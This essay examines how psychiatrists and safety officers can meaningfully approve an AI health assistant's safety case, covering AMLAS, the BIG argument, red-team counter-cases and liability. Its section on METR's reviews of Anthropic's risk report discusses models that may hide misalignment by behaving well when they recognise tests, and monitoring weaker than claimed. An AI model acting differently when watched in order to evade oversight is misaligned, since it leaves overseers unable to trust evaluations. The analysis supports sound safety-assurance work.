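England's health service already has a role much like this. Its standard DCB0129 applies to companies that make health software, and DCB0160 applies to organizations that deploy it. Both require a clinical safety officer, who is responsible for the product's safety and approves its safety case. The officer must be a registered clinician who knows risk management. The health assistant could have two such officers, one at the company that builds it and one at the health service. The supplier of the underlying language model probably has none, because it sells a general product.

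A psychiatrist could take this role or advise the person who holds it. Either way, the officer approves a file of engineering and test evidence that someone else produced. The officer therefore needs to know who vouches for each piece, which separate signatures would show.

### AMLAS and the clinician's part in it

The University of York's AMLAS method (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) shows developers how to build a safety case for a machine-learning component. It has six stages: defining the scope, setting safety requirements, managing data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. Each stage produces evidence and part of the safety argument.

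*Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning* adds advice for medical products. It recommends involving health professionals before the first stage, because engineers and safety specialists alone are unlikely to identify all the hazards in time. One technique it lists is a structured series of "what if" questions. A psychiatrist could easily lead this, asking, for example, what happens if the user is writing from a friend's phone, or if the person they are afraid of is in the room.

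The guidance then identifies where clinicians can help:

| AMLAS stage | Clinicians' contribution |
|---|---|
| Scope | Describe the clinical pathway and anticipate how people will use the product in it. |
| Safety requirements | Set requirements that make sense in the clinical setting. |
| Data | Judge whether the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. |
| Deployment | Write realistic scenarios and check that the requirements hold in practice. |

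Training and verification are missing from this list. That makes sense for a product like IDx-DR, where testers can compare the output with a reading center's grade. But verifying the health assistant means deciding whether a reply would help a suicidal person, so a psychiatrist has to take part. The guidance says its list isn't prescriptive, so a service can add verification to it.

The guidance also warns that a product that performs well may not be safe, since a good overall score can hide poor results on rare conditions. Under the guidance, the manufacturer and the organization using the product should agree on who monitors it and who manages changes. If a manufacturer says it can monitor safety without the user organization's help, the guidance recommends asking for clear evidence.

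### The BIG argument for general-purpose models

AMLAS suits models that developers train for one purpose, but the health assistant runs on a model that also writes poems and software. Habli and colleagues, also at York, propose a wider structure, the Balanced, Integrated and Grounded (BIG) argument, which has four parts. The examples for the health assistant are illustrative.

| Part | Subject | Example for the health assistant |
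|---|---|---|
| AI ethics | Trade-offs between safety and values such as privacy and fairness | Whether the assistant may alert a crisis team without the user's consent |
| AI system safety | Hazards and safeguards in everything around the model | The keyword check, the clinician on call and the shutdown procedure |
| Purpose-specific model | Data, requirements and tests for a model with one task | A separate detector of suicidal language, if the service adds one |
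| General-purpose model | Abilities, risks and guardrails of the underlying model | The supplier's evaluations and independent audits |

Most recent safety cases for advanced models concern only the last part. They address whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, for example, without considering any particular product. A supplier could make an excellent case of this kind without covering how its model answers a suicidal user at night. The BIG argument connects the supplier's evidence to the hazards of a specific use. The AI Clinician team did this when it turned doctors' concerns about sepsis treatment into limits on the model.

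In the ethics part, the psychiatrist can record a trade-off that a failure rate doesn't show. Alerting a crisis team without consent might save one user but discourage others from writing honestly. Habli and colleagues want the people affected, or their representatives, to be able to examine such decisions. Their paper illustrates the structure with examples, but these aren't evidence that safety cases built this way prevent more harm.

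### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's recent reports offer a test of whether outsiders can judge an argument like this, though on a much harder question than the health assistant's. One part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. It sets out eight claims, several with sub-claims, and a list of limitations, including that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes.

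In one of the eight claims, Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that its models have severe misalignment that affects all their behavior and that nobody has noticed. In two of the four sub-claims beneath it, Anthropic concludes that this is "unlikely", and in the other two only that it is "somewhat unlikely". Several modest reasons can add up to a strong conclusion only if they don't share a flaw, so a reader should check whether they do. For example, if models behave well whenever they recognize a test, Anthropic's experience with earlier models and its assessment of the new ones could both be misleading.

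METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, reviewed this part in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

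The reviewers had also read examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version of the report. These led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight because they relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. In November, METR published two documents based on much greater access. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again found that catastrophic risk had been low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, to avoid helping competitors.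 METR could share its main conclusions, but the public can't check most of the reasons for them.

These reviews show that outsiders can judge a safety case if they see the full version, and can accept its conclusion while rejecting much of its argument. A psychiatrist may need to do the same. Suppose the health assistant's pilot went well mainly because a clinician watched every conversation and stepped in. If the safety case credits the assistant, the service may withdraw the clinician and lose its main protection. Similarly, METR's main reason for agreeing with Anthropic will weaken as models become more capable.

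Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is premature to talk of auditing AI companies' claims about risk, because the companies seldom make structured claims that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. This objection is weaker for the health assistant, because an independent evaluator can check a 2% limit on missed emergencies.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR has too few staff and too little independence, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to step aside. METR's October criticism shows that its reviewers don't simply approve what they read, but it doesn't resolve the objection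 about authority. The same questions apply to a psychiatrist reviewing an assistant that their closest colleagues built.

### Confirmation bias

People who write a safety case know from the start what it is supposed to conclude. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The official review criticized the aircraft's safety case as a paperwork exercise, undermined by a widespread assumption that an aircraft with decades of service must be safe. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues that people who set out to prove a system safe tend to find supporting evidence and overlook the rest. She would have them look for ways it could be unsafe.

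Habli and colleagues acknowledge that a safety case can become bureaucratic if nobody changes how they think about safety. They also cite critics, including Leveson, who point out that there is little robust evidence that safety cases work as a form of regulation. Organizations adopt them largely because they seem sensible.

One remedy is to assign someone to attack the case. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* describes how Anthropic did this with an earlier risk report. An internal team with the same information checked the facts and wrote a critique, and METR wrote a separate review. Both disagreed with some details but accepted the conclusion. Their agreement is reassuring, but critics who shared the report's assumptions might also have agreed.

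The health service could ask a psychiatrist from another hospital to write the strongest short case that the assistant is dangerous. Suppose the psychiatrist finds in the transcripts that only 30 of the 313 simulated emergencies involved users who hinted at suicide, and that both misses were among them. The counter-case would read: "The assistant missed 2 of 30 people who only hinted. These results are consistent with missing almost one in five." Both cases calculate correctly from the same test results. The service could settle the matter by testing at least 149 new hints, all of which the assistant would have to handle correctly to meet the 2% limit.

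A counter-case takes a few days of an expert's time. It works best if its author hasn't helped design the assistant and if the service publishes it alongside the safety case, because a manager can easily ignore a critique that nobody else will see.

### When approval only shifts blame

A human signature can also make a product look safer without changing it. Lawton, Porter and Habli (2025), in *Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'*, warn that companies may turn clinicians into "liability sinks" by placing them at the end of the process as a final check. The clinicians would then draw blame away from people whose earlier decisions contributed to the harm.

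Lawton and colleagues studied six ways for clinicians to work with AI. British clinicians in diabetes care and obstetrics held mock consultations with actors, using a simulated AI tool. In some arrangements the tool only presented information, while at the other extreme it dealt with the patient elsewhere and the clinician approved or vetoed its decision. Clinicians and actors agreed that the clinician would be liable whatever happened, though their view doesn't settle the law. The researchers expect clinicians to switch off tools that seem burdensome or unfit for their work.

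The psychiatrist is more exposed in one respect than a clinician who approves one patient's treatment, because the psychiatrist approves thousands of conversations in advance and can't examine the patients. Automation bias makes this worse, since a psychiatrist with 200 pages of good test results may well overlook the one that matters. Habli and colleagues add that people can't oversee AI properly in a workplace where they don't feel safe disagreeing with it.

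The service can check whether approval is only a formality. It could tell the psychiatrist that a draft of the safety case may contain a deliberate error, then leave out the results for users who refuse help. If the psychiatrist signs that draft, the service learns before any patient uses the assistant that its review process doesn't work.

### Developers or doctors

In October 2026, the question of blame became part of the debate over the FDA's discussion paper. The provider groups Vaidya describes want developers to be accountable for their products, because developers can best evaluate those products.

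This argument is strong for anything that happens inside the model, because a hospital can't inspect the training data or retrain the model, and may not know when the supplier changes it. The argument is weaker for decisions the hospital makes, such as letting teenagers use an assistant meant for adults.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wants FDA to take safeguards into account, and the safeguard is often a clinician. A product might then count as less risky because a doctor reviews its output, while the doctor takes more of the blame when the review fails. FDA can set duties for device companies, but American courts, mostly under state law, decide who pays an injured patient. So even if the providers won at FDA, that wouldn't settle who is liable.

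A safety case can't settle it either, but can show which claim was false. The last column below is a proposal, and a court might disagree with it.

| What went wrong | False sub-claim | Who should answer for it |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier changed the model overnight, and replies no longer included the crisis line. | Patients use the tested version. | The supplier if it broke its contract, otherwise the service that accepted a weak one |
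| The assistant followed the specification, but its wording was clinically wrong. | The specified behavior is right. | The psychiatrist, and the service that adopted the specification |
| Reviewers reported missed emergencies for a month, and nobody acted. | We will notice failures and can stop the assistant. | The manager |
| The assistant missed an emergency, but its miss rate was below 2%. | None | The service as an organization |

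The last row is the most uncomfortable because everyone signed truthfully and someone still came to harm. The service releases the assistant knowing that it will miss some people, so the service should arrange compensation for them in advance. If it looks for an individual to blame instead, it will probably choose the psychiatrist, who signed the page about tolerable harm.

### Conditions for a meaningful sign-off

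A psychiatrist should sign only if the review could have led to a different decision. That requires at least six things:

- Access to raw failures. The psychiatrist reads the 2 missed emergencies and the 78 needless referrals, as well as the percentages. At ten minutes each, this takes about 13 hours. Anthropic's withheld examples changed METR's view of its monitoring, and a summary of them might not have.
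- Power to add cases. The psychiatrist writes new conversations, and the evaluator runs them before release. Otherwise the psychiatrist can judge only the situations that someone else thought of.
- Independence. The psychiatrist's pay, promotion and department budget don't depend on the launch, and the record discloses any close ties to the people who built the assistant.
- Time. The service sets aside paid days for the review and moves the launch date if a failure calls for another test.
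- Recorded dissent. The safety case includes refusals and the reasons for them, in the dissenters' own words. A reader who learned only that METR agreed with Anthropic would miss most of what its reviewers found.
- Power to refuse. The assistant stays closed to patients if the psychiatrist doesn't sign. If an executive can overrule the refusal, the executive does so in writing and takes over the psychiatrist's claims.

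The power to refuse matters most, because without it the health service could grant the other five and still ignore the result. If its psychiatrist has no more power than Utah's medical licensing board had over Doctronic's pilot, the safety case should say that the psychiatrist was consulted, not that they approved the assistant.
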